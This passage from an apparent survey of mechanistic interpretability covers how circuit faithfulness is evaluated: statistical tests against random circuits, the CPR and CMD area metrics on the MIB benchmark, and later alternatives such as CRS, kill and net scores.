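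1. Remove an edge $e$ from the circuit and compute $\delta(e)$, the average over prompts of the absolute change in the score.
2. Return to the original circuit and add a random path from the input to the output that contains at least one new edge.
3. Remove one of the new edges at random and measure the change in the same way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. They used 10,000 added edges for IOI and Greater-Than and 1,000 for the other circuits.
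5. Count how often $\delta(e)$ is larger than the change from removing an added edge.

The null hypothesis is that $e$ wins more than 90% of these comparisons. Rejecting it means that $e$ is unnecessary, and one unnecessary edge is enough for the circuit to fail. Since testing many edges produces some rejections by chance, the test divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of edges tested (the Bonferroni correction), which gives 0.001 for a circuit of 50 edges. An edge that wins 700 of 1,000 comparisons is clearly unnecessary at that threshold. An edge that wins 880 has a p-value of about 0.02, so the test does not reject the null hypothesis, even though the edge won less than 90% of its comparisons.

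The procedure assumes that the random paths are irrelevant. If the circuit is missing something, a random path may restore part of it, and the real edges are then compared with edges that matter. Redundancy is also a problem, because the test removes one edge at a time without first knocking out the alternatives, whereas Wang and colleagues do knock them out first. For example, the test would probably reject edges from both routes of the OR model, although the model uses them.

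### Synthetic and discovered circuits

Shi and colleagues tested six circuits. They knew the correct circuit for two of these because they had built the transformers with Tracr. One transformer reverses a sequence, and the other computes the proportion of x tokens, a task that Miller and colleagues also used. Two more circuits, IOI and Greater-Than, come from GPT-2 small. The last two, the docstring circuit and an induction circuit, come from small transformers without MLP layers. The induction circuit repeats an earlier continuation, so after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" it should predict "ley".

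| Circuit | Share of prompts where it beats the model | Independence p-value | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, reverse | identical scores | 1.000 | pass | pass | pass |
| Tracr, proportion | identical scores | 1.000 | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | 0.03 | 0.669 | fail | pass | pass |
| IOI | 0.24 | 0.01 | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | 0.07 | 0.000 | fail | fail | fail |
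| Docstring | 0.10 | 0.01 | fail | fail | disputed |

The caption of the paper's main results table wrongly says that a tick means the null hypothesis was rejected. The p-values in the appendix show that a tick means the circuit passed.

The main text reports that the docstring circuit is minimal, but according to the appendix, only the induction and Tracr circuits pass the test, and fewer than half of the docstring edges stand out from the random ones. The main text also reports that the random edges had almost no effect in this small model, so even a weak edge could have a larger effect. Until someone reruns the test, the docstring circuit is poor evidence in either direction.

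All the discovered circuits failed the equivalence test, whereas the synthetic ones behaved as the theory predicts. This shows that the tests can recognize a correct circuit, at least in a model built to contain one. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often the tests would pass a wrong circuit.

They also deleted edges from the circuits, from least to most important. The Greater-Than circuit could lose about half its edges and keep its faithfulness, and the IOI circuit could lose about 20%. The IOI circuit's score rose and fell as they deleted edges, which they attribute to mechanisms such as the negative name movers.

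### Comparing faithfulness with random circuits

For the sufficiency test, Shi and colleagues measure unfaithfulness $F$ as the squared difference between the circuit's score and the model's, averaged over prompts. Lower is better, and errors in opposite directions can't cancel. With $C^r$ as a random circuit, the null hypothesis is

$$P\big(F(C) < F(C^r)\big) < q^*,$$

where $q^*$ is 0.9. To draw a random circuit, they take random walks from the input to the output and add each path until the circuit has the required number of edges. They draw 100 of these circuits and count how many are less faithful than the candidate.

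Suppose a circuit has a normalized faithfulness of 0.80. We draw 100 random circuits of the same size, and their scores average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.20. Four of them score between 0.80 and 1, and none scores above 1, so the candidate beats 96. If its true win rate were exactly 90%, the probability of 96 or more wins would be

$$\sum_{k=96}^{100} \binom{100}{k}\, 0.9^{k}\, 0.1^{100-k} \approx 0.024.$$

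We can therefore reject the null hypothesis and conclude that the circuit beats more than 90% of random circuits. With 95 wins, the p-value would be 0.058 and we could not reject it.

The test result depends on the spread of the random circuits' scores as much as on the candidate's score. If the random circuits all scored between 0.74 and 0.78, the candidate would score higher in all 100 comparisons and the p-value would be about 0.00003, but the candidate would be barely better than a random circuit. A paper should report the random circuits' scores along with the p-value.

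*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares a circuit of six attention heads with 200 random sets of six heads, in a transformer that classifies sprays of particles in physics data. The circuit had an AUC (a measure of how well a classifier separates two classes, where 1 is perfect) of 0.953. The random sets had a mean AUC of 0.869 and a standard deviation of 0.125. The circuit is only 0.67 standard deviations above the mean, which would put it near the 75th percentile of a normal distribution. But only eight random sets did as well, so it is actually at the 96th percentile. A few very bad random sets widened the spread, so counting the sets that did as well is more reliable here than a z-score. Those eight sets also show that the circuit isn't the only small set of heads that works well.

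### Larger random circuits and knockouts

Researchers can make the sufficiency test harder by enlarging the random circuits. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits still beat random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, while the docstring and induction circuits beat those with 30%. These results are less impressive than they sound, because even a large random circuit usually lacks part of the mechanism. If a random circuit includes each edge with a probability of 90%, it contains all of a given 50-edge circuit only 0.5% of the time.

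The partial necessity test checks whether removing a discovered circuit does more damage than removing a random one. All four discovered circuits passed when Shi and colleagues drew the random circuits from each discovered circuit's complement, but the docstring circuit no longer passed when they drew them from the whole model.

For IOI and Greater-Than, ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating the circuit alone under counterfactual patching, but not under zero ablation. This may be because patching everything reproduces the corrupted run, which favours neither name in IOI, while patching only the circuit can leave components that push towards the wrong name. Shi and colleagues conclude that knockout damage alone can't establish a circuit's quality. The choice of ablation can change the test's result even when the circuit and the random draws stay the same.

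### How many random draws are enough

With $q^* = 0.9$, the test needs at least 29 random circuits to reject the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level, because $0.9^{28}$ is still above 0.05. With 20, it can't reject the null hypothesis even if the circuit beats them all. Showing that a circuit beats 99% of random circuits takes at least 299 draws. With 100 draws, a circuit that beats them all can only be shown to beat about 97% of random circuits, since $0.97^{100}$ is just under 0.05.

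*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a test that needs fewer draws. Its p-value is $(k+1)/(B+1)$, where $B$ is the number of random draws and $k$ is the number that do at least as well as the circuit. If none do, 20 draws are enough to get below 0.05. For the 0.80 circuit, the p-value is 5/101, or 0.0495. It measures how surprising the circuit's score would be for a random circuit, whereas the binomial test checks whether the circuit beats at least a chosen share of random circuits.

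*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* handles null results more carefully than Shi and colleagues do. It found no reliable sign that circuits work better on the kind of tokens used to find them, and it reports that its test had an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy advantage of 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. A circuit that passes the equivalence or independence test needs a similar statement, because otherwise readers can't tell whether it passed because it is good or because the sample was small.

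### How to draw the random circuits

Random circuits built by choosing edges one at a time are easier to beat than those built from complete paths. In GPT-2 small, only 157 of the 32,491 edges lead to the logits, so about 62% of random sets of 100 edges contain none of them and score exactly the same as the empty circuit. Shi and colleagues avoid this by using random walks. Khadka replaced each of seven discovered circuits with a random subgraph of equal size, and all seven replacements had a faithfulness of 0.00. The number of edges alone therefore doesn't explain the original scores, but any partly working circuit would also have beaten these replacements.

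A random control is stronger when it matches the circuit on more properties. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, matched random heads to the circuit's heads by layer as well as number. They chose eight heads in Pythia-410M using prompts made of repeated symbols, then tested them on a different task, deciding which of two states had more written reports supporting it. Ablating the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for the random sets. Because the random heads came from the same layers, depth alone does not explain the larger drop.

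The result can also depend on how the random sets are weighted. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) measured the overlap between circuits from a dense model and from a version with 75% of its weights removed. The overlap was 0.142, compared with an average of 0.117 for random sets of the same size (p = 0.10) and 0.137 for random sets that favoured high-scoring edges (p = 0.39). Much of the apparent similarity therefore came from edges that tend to score highly in both models.

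Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used an even harder control, the circuit for a different task. They studied circuits of attention heads and MLP layers for six tasks in five language models. Zero-ablating a task's circuit usually hurt accuracy more than ablating the same number of random components of each type. Matching by type matters because MLP layers are about 4% of the components in Llama-3.2-3B but up to 41% of a circuit.

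Yet ablating another task's circuit lowered accuracy nearly as much. For circuits found with a version of EAP that uses integrated gradients, ablating a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 points more than ablating other tasks' circuits did on average. With RelP, the difference was 5.4 points. The circuits shared many MLP layers, which Li and Subramani suggest do general work that every task needs. A circuit can thus beat random components by a wide margin without being very specific to its task. Circuits of individual MLP neurons were far more specific, with differences of 29.4 and 26.8 points for the two methods, respectively.

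### Random networks and exhaustive search

A random circuit is also an unfair baseline for a circuit that an algorithm selected from thousands of candidates. Wu and Barez partly corrected for this by using the best of ten random circuits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a stronger control, running the whole search on a network with the same architecture but random weights. If the search finds an equally good circuit there, its result for the trained model is weak evidence of a learned mechanism. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found apparent responses to social situations in a dead salmon.

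Researchers can use random networks to test the search method and random subgraphs to test one circuit within a particular model. A circuit could pass one control and fail the other, so those who propose both a method and a circuit need both controls.

When a set of components is small enough, researchers can test every combination instead of sampling. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) scored all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads in GPT-2 small on IOI, using 2,048 prompt pairs. It also checked all 144 heads and found that no single head or pair was sufficient by its criterion, which random sampling couldn't have established. However, ranking heads to choose a small set can leave out those that matter only in combination.

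## Faithfulness curves and the area under them

Random controls and exhaustive search evaluate one circuit at a time. They can't rank discovery methods, because most methods don't produce a single circuit. EAP, for example, gives every edge an importance score, and the researcher decides how many edges to keep. Suppose one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.50 with 1% of the model's edges and 0.80 with 5%, while another's have 0.30 and 0.95. The first method is better at 1% and the second at 5%, so a paper that compares them at a single size can make either look better.

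In MIB, Mueller and colleagues score each method at ten circuit sizes, so that the comparison doesn't depend on the researcher's choice of a single cutoff. They plot faithfulness against circuit size and report two areas, one under the curve and one between the curve and a faithfulness of 1.

### Building the curve

The procedure for one method, model and task has four steps.

1. Use the training prompts to give every edge or node an importance score.
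2. For each size $k$ in 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100%, build a circuit $C_k$ that contains at most that share of the model's edges.
3. Run each circuit on the test prompts with counterfactual patching and compute its normalized faithfulness $f(C_k)$.
4. Plot $f$ against $k$.

In step 2, Mueller and colleagues usually keep the highest-scoring edges, but this can produce a circuit with no complete path from input to output. The alternative is to start at the logits and repeatedly add the highest-scoring edge that connects to the circuit so far. In their tests, only the information flow routes method needed this.

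A size in percent also has to mean the same thing for circuits made of edges, nodes and neurons. Mueller and colleagues use a weighted edge count:

$$|C| = \sum_{(u,v)\in C} \frac{|N_u \cap N_C|}{|N_u|},$$

where $N_u$ is the set of neurons in node $u$ and $N_C$ is the set of neurons in the circuit. "Neuron" here means any single coordinate of a node's output vector. A node costs as much as all its outgoing edges, and a quarter of a node's neurons cost a quarter of that.

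The number of edges a node counts for therefore depends on its position. In GPT-2 small, a head in the first layer has 409 outgoing edges (396 to head inputs, 12 to MLP layers and one to the logits), or 1.3% of the model's 32,491. A head in the last layer has only two. The first-layer head is too large for any of the four smallest circuits. This would leave a node-level method with several empty circuits, so Mueller and colleagues run their node-level methods on single neurons. If only 192 of its 768 neurons are included, the same head counts as about 102 edges.

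### Computing CPR and CMD

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk.$$

A high CPR is good, and so is a CMD near 0. With only ten points on the curve, Mueller and colleagues approximate both integrals by the trapezoidal rule, which multiplies the distance between neighbouring sizes by the average of the two values:

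$$\text{CPR} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{9} (k_{i+1} - k_i)\, \frac{f(C_{k_i}) + f(C_{k_{i+1}})}{2}.$$

For CMD, $|1-f|$ takes the place of $f$. The faithfulness values in this table are invented.

| Size | $f$ | $\lvert 1-f\rvert$ | Distance to next size | Area for CPR | Area for CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.0009 |
| 0.2% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.003 | 0.0009 | 0.0021 |
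| 0.5% | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.005 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 1% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.0070 | 0.0030 |
| 2% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.0270 | 0.0030 |
| 5% | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.05 | 0.0550 | 0.0050 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1200 | 0.0200 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3450 | 0.0450 |
| 50% | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5250 | 0.0250 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 0.0 | | | |
| Total | | | 0.999 | 1.08 | 0.11 |

The sizes start at 0.1%, so a method whose circuits match the model perfectly at every size gets a CPR of 0.999.

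The two totals separate how far the curve runs above 1 from how far it runs below. Call the area above 1 the overshoot $O$ and the area missing below 1 the shortfall $D$. Then

$$\text{CPR} = 0.999 + O - D, \qquad \text{CMD} = O + D.$$

In the table, $O$ is 0.095 and $D$ is 0.011. Overshoot raises CPR and can hide a shortfall, whereas CMD counts both as errors.

The value of CMD depends on how an implementation handles a curve that crosses 1 between two sizes. If $f$ is 0.8 at one size and 1.2 at the next, applying the trapezoidal rule to $|1-f|$ gives an average deviation of 0.2. Interpolating $f$ linearly before taking the absolute value gives 0.1.

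### Which sizes carry the area

The ten sizes are spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, but the integral runs over a linear one. Sizes above 20% therefore account for 80% of the total area, and sizes below 1% account for 0.9%. CPR gives the faithfulness of the 50% circuit a weight of 0.40 and that of the 1% circuit a weight of 0.0075. In GPT-2 small, a circuit with half the edges has more than 16,000 of them, which is too many to serve as an explanation.

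The full model always has a faithfulness of 1 and a weight of 0.25, so it adds 0.25 to every method's CPR. A method whose circuits recover nothing until they contain more than half the edges would have $f = 0$ at the first nine sizes, giving it a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75.

Random circuits do about as badly. Mueller and colleagues gave every edge a random score between −1 and 1 and averaged the results over three random seeds. Depending on the model and task, these circuits had a CMD between 0.68 and 0.75 and a CPR between 0.25 and 0.32. A CMD of 0.7 is therefore close to the score of a method that uses no information about the task.

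### Results in MIB

The circuit track of MIB covers four tasks:

- IOI, with a third name in the corrupted prompt.
- Arithmetic, the addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits, with different numbers in the corrupted prompt.
- MCQA, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object that the prompt has just described.
- ARC, a set of school science questions in an easy and a challenging part, also with four options.

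The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Gemma-2 with 2 billion and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. Each model is used only on tasks it can do. The datasets range from 10,000 training prompts and 1,000 public test prompts for IOI to 110 and 50 for MCQA.

The table below includes five methods besides EAP. Exact edge patching ablates each edge in turn and measures the effect. EAP-IG-inputs combines EAP with integrated gradients, using five steps between the corrupted and clean input embeddings, and NAP-IG does something similar for nodes. UGS (uniform gradient sampling) learns a mask over all edges at once, trained to keep the output distribution close to the model's. Information flow routes scores an edge by how similar the sender's output is to the receiver's input, without ablation. Each cell gives CPR and then CMD on the public test set.

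| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | IOI, Gemma-2 | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | ARC Challenge, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.28, 0.72 | 0.30, 0.69 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.25, 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 2.30, 0.02 | 1.21, 0.49 | – | – | – |
| EAP | 1.20, 0.03 | 0.26, 0.15 | 1.29, 0.06 | 0.55, 0.01 | 0.82, 0.18 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.85, 0.03 | 1.63, 0.02 | 3.20, 0.04 | 0.99, 0.00 | 0.98, 0.22 |
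| UGS | 0.97, 0.03 | 0.98, 0.03 | – | – | – |
| NAP-IG | 0.76, 0.27 | 0.29, 0.20 | 1.52, 0.26 | 0.39, 0.18 | 0.26, 0.67 |
| Information flow routes | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.31, 0.69 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.89, 0.22 | 0.24, 0.76 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG-inputs is the best method on average for both metrics. Node-level methods did poorly, probably because including a node adds so many edges to the circuit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* later ranked RelP first among attribution methods on this benchmark.

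More surprisingly, exact patching did not always score best. On IOI it was among the best methods for GPT-2 small, but its CMD for Qwen-2.5 was 0.49, compared with 0.02 for the gradient-based estimate. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer prompts because it is slow, which may explain part of the gap. The effects of single edges may also fail to predict what happens when thousands of edges are ablated together.

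### A CPR of 3.20 beside a CMD of 0.04

In the table, EAP-IG-inputs has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 on IOI in Gemma-2. No single curve can have both values, because $O + D$ is never smaller than $O - D$, so CMD is at least CPR minus 0.999. A curve with a CPR of 3.20 must have a CMD of at least 2.20.

The two numbers come from different circuits built from the same importance scores. Mueller and colleagues keep the edges with the highest signed scores for CPR and those with the largest absolute scores for CMD. The table therefore doesn't show that EAP-IG-inputs finds a single circuit that both outperforms Gemma-2 threefold and matches it closely.

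The table's rows for UGS and information flow routes support this explanation. These methods never give an edge a negative score, so both rules pick the same edges. Their numbers are compatible with a single curve throughout the table. For UGS on GPT-2 small, CPR and CMD add up to 1.00, as they should if the curve never rises above 1.

Circuits built to perform well can also recover much less than those built from absolute scores. On IOI in Qwen-2.5, EAP has a CPR of 0.26, slightly below the random circuits, and a CMD of 0.15. A curve with a CPR of 0.26 would have a CMD of at least 0.74, so the two scores must come from different curves. The signed ranking may do worse here because EAP gave some helpful edges a negative score, which put them at the bottom.

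A paper that reports CPR and CMD should therefore state the selection rule for each. Reporting both areas for both sets of circuits would be better still, because the inequality $|\text{CPR} - 0.999| \le \text{CMD}$ only works as a check when both areas come from the same circuits.

### What a CPR far above 1 rewards

The full model contributes 0.25 to every CPR, and the nine smaller circuits share a total weight of 0.749. A CPR of 3.20 therefore requires these circuits to have a weighted average faithfulness of $(3.20 - 0.25)/0.749$, or about 3.9. Measured from the empty circuit, their average preference for the right name is nearly four times Gemma-2's.

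Most of the weight falls on circuits with 20% and 50% of the edges, so the score mainly depends on how well the method identifies edges that work against the right answer and leaves them out of these large circuits. This is useful for finding out what hurts a model's performance, but it is weak evidence of whether a circuit of 300 edges explains the behaviour.

A method that reproduced the model exactly at every circuit size would rank low on CPR. UGS nearly does this on IOI in GPT-2 small, with a CMD of 0.03, but its CPR of 0.97 is about half that of EAP-IG-inputs. Mueller and colleagues find this unsurprising because UGS is trained to stay close to the model, not to maximize performance.

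### The 2025 shared task

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used MIB. Three teams submitted eight methods to the circuit track. For each model and task, a team had to upload either importance scores or nine circuits, one for each size below 100%, and the organizers scored the submissions on private test prompts.

Mondorf and colleagues combined existing methods. Their best entry, a hybrid ensemble, averages the edge scores of EAP, two versions of EAP-IG and a learned mask that starts from EAP-IG scores.

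Nikankin and colleagues kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how edges are selected for the circuit. They recomputed the scores on resamples of the training data and dropped edges whose scores had unstable signs. They then filled a fixed share of the circuit with the edges that had the highest positive scores, and chose the rest by absolute value. They also replaced greedy construction with integer linear programming, which searches for the best allowed combination of edges.

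Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges.

These are the CPR values on IOI. The first two rows are Mueller and colleagues' measurements of the baseline on the public and private test sets.

| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen-2.5 | Gemma-2 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs, public test set | 1.85 | 1.63 | 3.20 | 2.08 |
| EAP-IG-inputs, private test set | 1.89 | 1.73 | 3.03 | 2.04 |
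| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 1.88 | – | – |
| Stable edges, sign ratio, linear programming | 1.89 | 1.71 | 3.01 | 2.39 |
| Path effects | 2.24 | 0.35 | – | – |

Arad and colleagues label all their results as private test scores, but their baseline numbers are identical to the public ones. The edge selection of Nikankin and colleagues improves CPR over the public baseline for GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5, but it only ties the private baseline for GPT-2 small and falls slightly behind it for Qwen-2.5. Its gain for Llama-3.1 and the gains of the hybrid ensemble remain against the private baseline.

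There was little room to improve CMD. Nikankin and colleagues reached 0.02 for GPT-2 small and 0.01 for Qwen-2.5, values EAP-IG had already achieved on the private test set. On MCQA in Llama-3.1, their CMD was 0.45, while that of EAP-IG-inputs was 0.14. The path method was strong on GPT-2 small but not much better than random circuits on IOI in Qwen-2.5, so a method's result on one model is weak evidence of how it will do on another.

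### The leaderboard since then

MIB also has a public leaderboard for new submissions, with one table for CPR and one for CMD. Each table has two summary columns. "Average" is the plain mean over all models and tasks. "Score" is the mean after each value is passed through a sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, which keeps it between 0 and 1 so that no single task dominates. The Score column is hard to read for CMD because a perfect CMD of 0 becomes 0.50 and a random circuit's 0.75 becomes 0.68.

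Recent methods have quickly raised CPR. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) introduces GIM, which addresses a weakness of gradients. If an attention head draws the same information from two positions, lowering the attention score of one only shifts attention to the other. The output barely changes, so the gradient makes both positions look unimportant. GIM computes this gradient with flatter attention weights, which keeps it from vanishing. It also treats layer normalization as fixed and halves gradients that would otherwise count an input twice. On the public test set, GIM had an average CPR of 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG-inputs and 0.27 for random circuits. On CMD it was about as good as EAP-IG.

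The highest CPR so far belongs to Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*. In September 2026, the edge-level version of their method, MAttr, was first on the leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, while the runner-up had 1.95. MAttr learns one score for each component:

1. All scores start at 0.
2. Each training step draws a prompt pair and a random circuit size $k$, with every size equally likely.
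3. The scores determine how much of each component's clean activation to keep, from 0 to 1, so that the kept amounts add up to $k$. The corrupted activation fills in the rest.
4. The training then adjusts the scores to increase the logit difference.

Because every step uses a different size, one training run gives a ranking that works for all sizes. The objective is nearly the same as CPR, since it averages the logit difference over sizes on a linear scale. First place on CPR is therefore expected, because the method trains for it directly. Testing on the private prompts only confirms that the result carries over to new prompts.

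An average of 5.6 means that the nine smaller circuits have a weighted faithfulness of about 7.1, which is far from the model's behaviour. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) tested the node-level circuits that Arora and colleagues released. They added up $1 - \text{CMD}$ over twelve combinations of model and task and got 1.0, which corresponds to an average CMD of about 0.92. Circuits that recover nothing until they contain half the model would have a CMD of 0.75. The sum for *Slaying the Hydra*'s own method was 9.1, an average CMD of about 0.24.

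### Does CMD punish the detection of negative components?

Edin and colleagues object that CMD penalizes methods for correctly identifying components that work against the right answer. Circuits for CMD consist of the components with the largest absolute scores, so a method that correctly finds a strong negative component will include it early, which lowers faithfulness and raises CMD. They report CMD only in an appendix.

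Whether this happens depends on the model. In the earlier example, five components have effects of +5, −3, +2, −1 and +1, and the full logit difference is 4. Adding them in the correct order of absolute effect gives scores that deviate from 1 by 0.20 on average. A method that misses the negative components and adds them last gives scores of 1.25, 1.75, 2.00, 1.25 and 1.00, which deviate by 0.45 on average, so the correct method scores better in this case.

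Now suppose that ten components add 0.5 each and one subtracts 1, so the full logit difference is again 4. The correct order begins with the negative component, and faithfulness climbs from −0.25 to 1. The average deviation over the eleven circuit sizes is 0.63. If a method overlooks the negative component and adds it last, the average deviation is only 0.35, so the objection is right for this model.

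The problem is more with the rule for choosing components than with the area itself. The leaderboard accepts nine ready-made circuits, so a method that knows the components' signs can use them, for example by balancing each negative component with enough positive ones, which is roughly how the ratio rule of Nikankin and colleagues works. CMD's purpose can also be defended. It is meant to reward closeness to the model, and circuits whose curve stays above 1 because they omit the negative components are not close to the model.

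### Areas that undervalue small circuits

Circuit sizes below 1% also hardly affect the area under either metric, even though researchers look for circuits because they want a small part of the model that explains a behaviour. Arora and colleagues make this criticism of CPR, although their method scores best on it. They also criticize CPR for having no upper limit, which lets overshoot at some sizes make up for a shortfall at others.

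Arora and colleagues' alternative, compactness, replaces faithfulness with accuracy, the share of prompts on which the circuit gives the right answer a higher logit than the corrupted prompt's answer. Accuracy can't exceed 1. Compactness also changes the scale, averaging accuracy over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy is less sensitive to partial effects than the logit difference.

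Vaidyanathan and colleagues keep faithfulness but cap it. Their circuit recognition score (CRS) for a curve $h$ measured at sizes $\ell_1 < \dots < \ell_J$ is

$$\text{CRS}(h) = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j \min\{1, h(\ell_j)\}}{\sum_{j} w_j}.$$

The weight $w_j$ is the local spacing of the sizes on a logarithmic scale. It is half the distance between the two neighbouring sizes or, for the first and last sizes, the distance to the only neighbour. With MIB's ten sizes, each weight is between 9% and 11% of the total, so the 0.1% circuit counts about as much as the 50% circuit.

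The three summaries can disagree completely. These four curves are invented, and all of them reach 1 at the full model.

| Curve | CPR | CMD | CRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 at every size from 0.1% to 50% | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| 0 up to 2%, then 1 from 5% | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| 0 up to 2%, then 3 from 5% to 50% | 2.40 | 1.46 | 0.50 |
| 0 up to 50% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.09 |

The third curve has the best CPR, the second has the best CMD, and the first has the best CRS. In GPT-2 small, the first method recovers 90% of the behaviour with 32 edges, while the second recovers nothing with 649. The second method has a CMD of 0.03, as do EAP, EAP-IG-inputs and UGS on IOI in GPT-2 small. A CMD of 0.03 guarantees a good match at large circuit sizes, but a method can reach it without finding any useful small circuit.

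Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a case of this in Qwen3-1.7B on subject-verb agreement. One curve rose from the smallest circuits, while the other stayed at 0 until a circuit size of about 1% and then overshot. The late curve scored better on CPR (1.01 against 0.94) and slightly better on CMD (0.05 against 0.06), but the early curve had the higher CRS (0.76 against 0.59).

CRS counts a faithfulness of 3 the same as a faithfulness of 1, so it doesn't distinguish a circuit that matches the model from one that exaggerates the model's behaviour, as the second and third curves in the table show. The score also depends on the smallest circuit size the researcher tests. Adding a size of 0.01%, where most circuits fail, would lower nearly every CRS, so two scores are comparable only if they use the same sizes.

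### Kill and net

Vaidyanathan and colleagues apply CRS to two more curves besides faithfulness. The first, "kill", is 1 minus the complement score, so its target is 1:

$$\text{Kill}(C) = \frac{m(M) - m(M \setminus C)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)} = 1 - f(M \setminus C).$$

(In their paper the symbol $\varnothing$ stands for patching nothing, which is the full model, and not for the empty circuit.)

The second curve, "net", subtracts the damage that the same ablation does to the model's other tasks:

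$$\text{Net}(C) = \min\{1, \text{Kill}(C)\} - \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j \in T} \max\{0, \text{Kill}_j(C)\},$$

where $T$ is the set of other tasks and $\text{Kill}_j$ is the kill on task $j$. A circuit that stops every task equally gets a net of 0. The cap and the floor prevent extra damage to the target, or an accidental improvement on another task, from raising the score.

Their discovery method, JuntaLearner, trains on sets of attention heads. It repeatedly draws a set, patches it with corrupted activations and favours sets that lower the logit difference the most. The sets start large, so that a head and its backup can fall in the same set, and shrink during training. The method can also hold later heads at their clean values to stop them from compensating.

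The comparison with other methods covers five tasks in each of GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the mean CRS over the fifteen task-model combinations, and its last column gives the lowest single net score. "Signed" means that the heads are ordered by signed effect instead of absolute effect.

| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net | Lowest net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each case | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
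| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Patching one head at a time, signed | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| EAP, signed | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| MAttr | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| EAP-IG, signed | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 | −0.10 |
| EAP-IG, absolute | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.20 | −0.11 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner is at most 0.01 ahead of patching one head at a time. Some of its larger lead in the first row may come from selection, because that row reports the setting with the highest CRS in each case, out of 24 to 76 that the researchers tried. JuntaLearner has a clearer advantage in speed on the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, where training took 14 to 16 minutes and patching every head took 97. It was slower on the two smaller models.

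The kill and net columns measure effects that faithfulness does not. MAttr is close to the best methods on faithfulness but far behind on net. This may be because MAttr is trained by keeping the circuit clean and corrupting everything else, as in the faithfulness test, whereas JuntaLearner is trained by corrupting the circuit. In Qwen3-1.7B, signed EAP-IG matched the strongest methods on kill in four of the five tasks, but its net was negative on three. It often ranked the same heads highest across tasks, so removing them damaged other tasks more than the target.

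Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured kill and net for the top 1 to 25 heads. Over that range, the logarithmic weights give the top head 19% of the CRS and the top two heads about a third. A method that ranks its first few heads in a different order can therefore score much lower, even if its top 25 heads are the same.

They also ran JuntaLearner on MIB, with one untuned run per case. It beat MAttr on kill and net under all three summaries, while MAttr had higher CRS and CPR for faithfulness. For kill and net, they ranked only attention heads, not MLP layers. On IOI in GPT-2 small, patching the first MLP layer alone stops every task, so any ranking that includes it reaches full kill at once.

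## Overlap with a reference circuit against faithfulness

CPR, CMD and CRS all require running the ablated model. Researchers can avoid this by counting how many components a new circuit shares with a reference circuit that they assume is correct. Conmy and colleagues evaluated ACDC mainly this way, and later papers did the same. For example, *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) ranks methods by how well they recover the nodes of manually discovered circuits.

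### Measuring overlap

Let $C$ be the discovered circuit and $R$ the reference, each written as a set of nodes or a set of edges. Three ratios are common:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|C\cap R|}{|C|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|C\cap R|}{|R|}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|C\cap R|}{|C\cup R|}.$$

Precision falls when the discovered circuit contains components that the reference lacks, and recall falls when it misses components that the reference has. Intersection over union (IoU), also called Jaccard similarity, falls in both cases and has the same value whichever circuit is treated as the reference.

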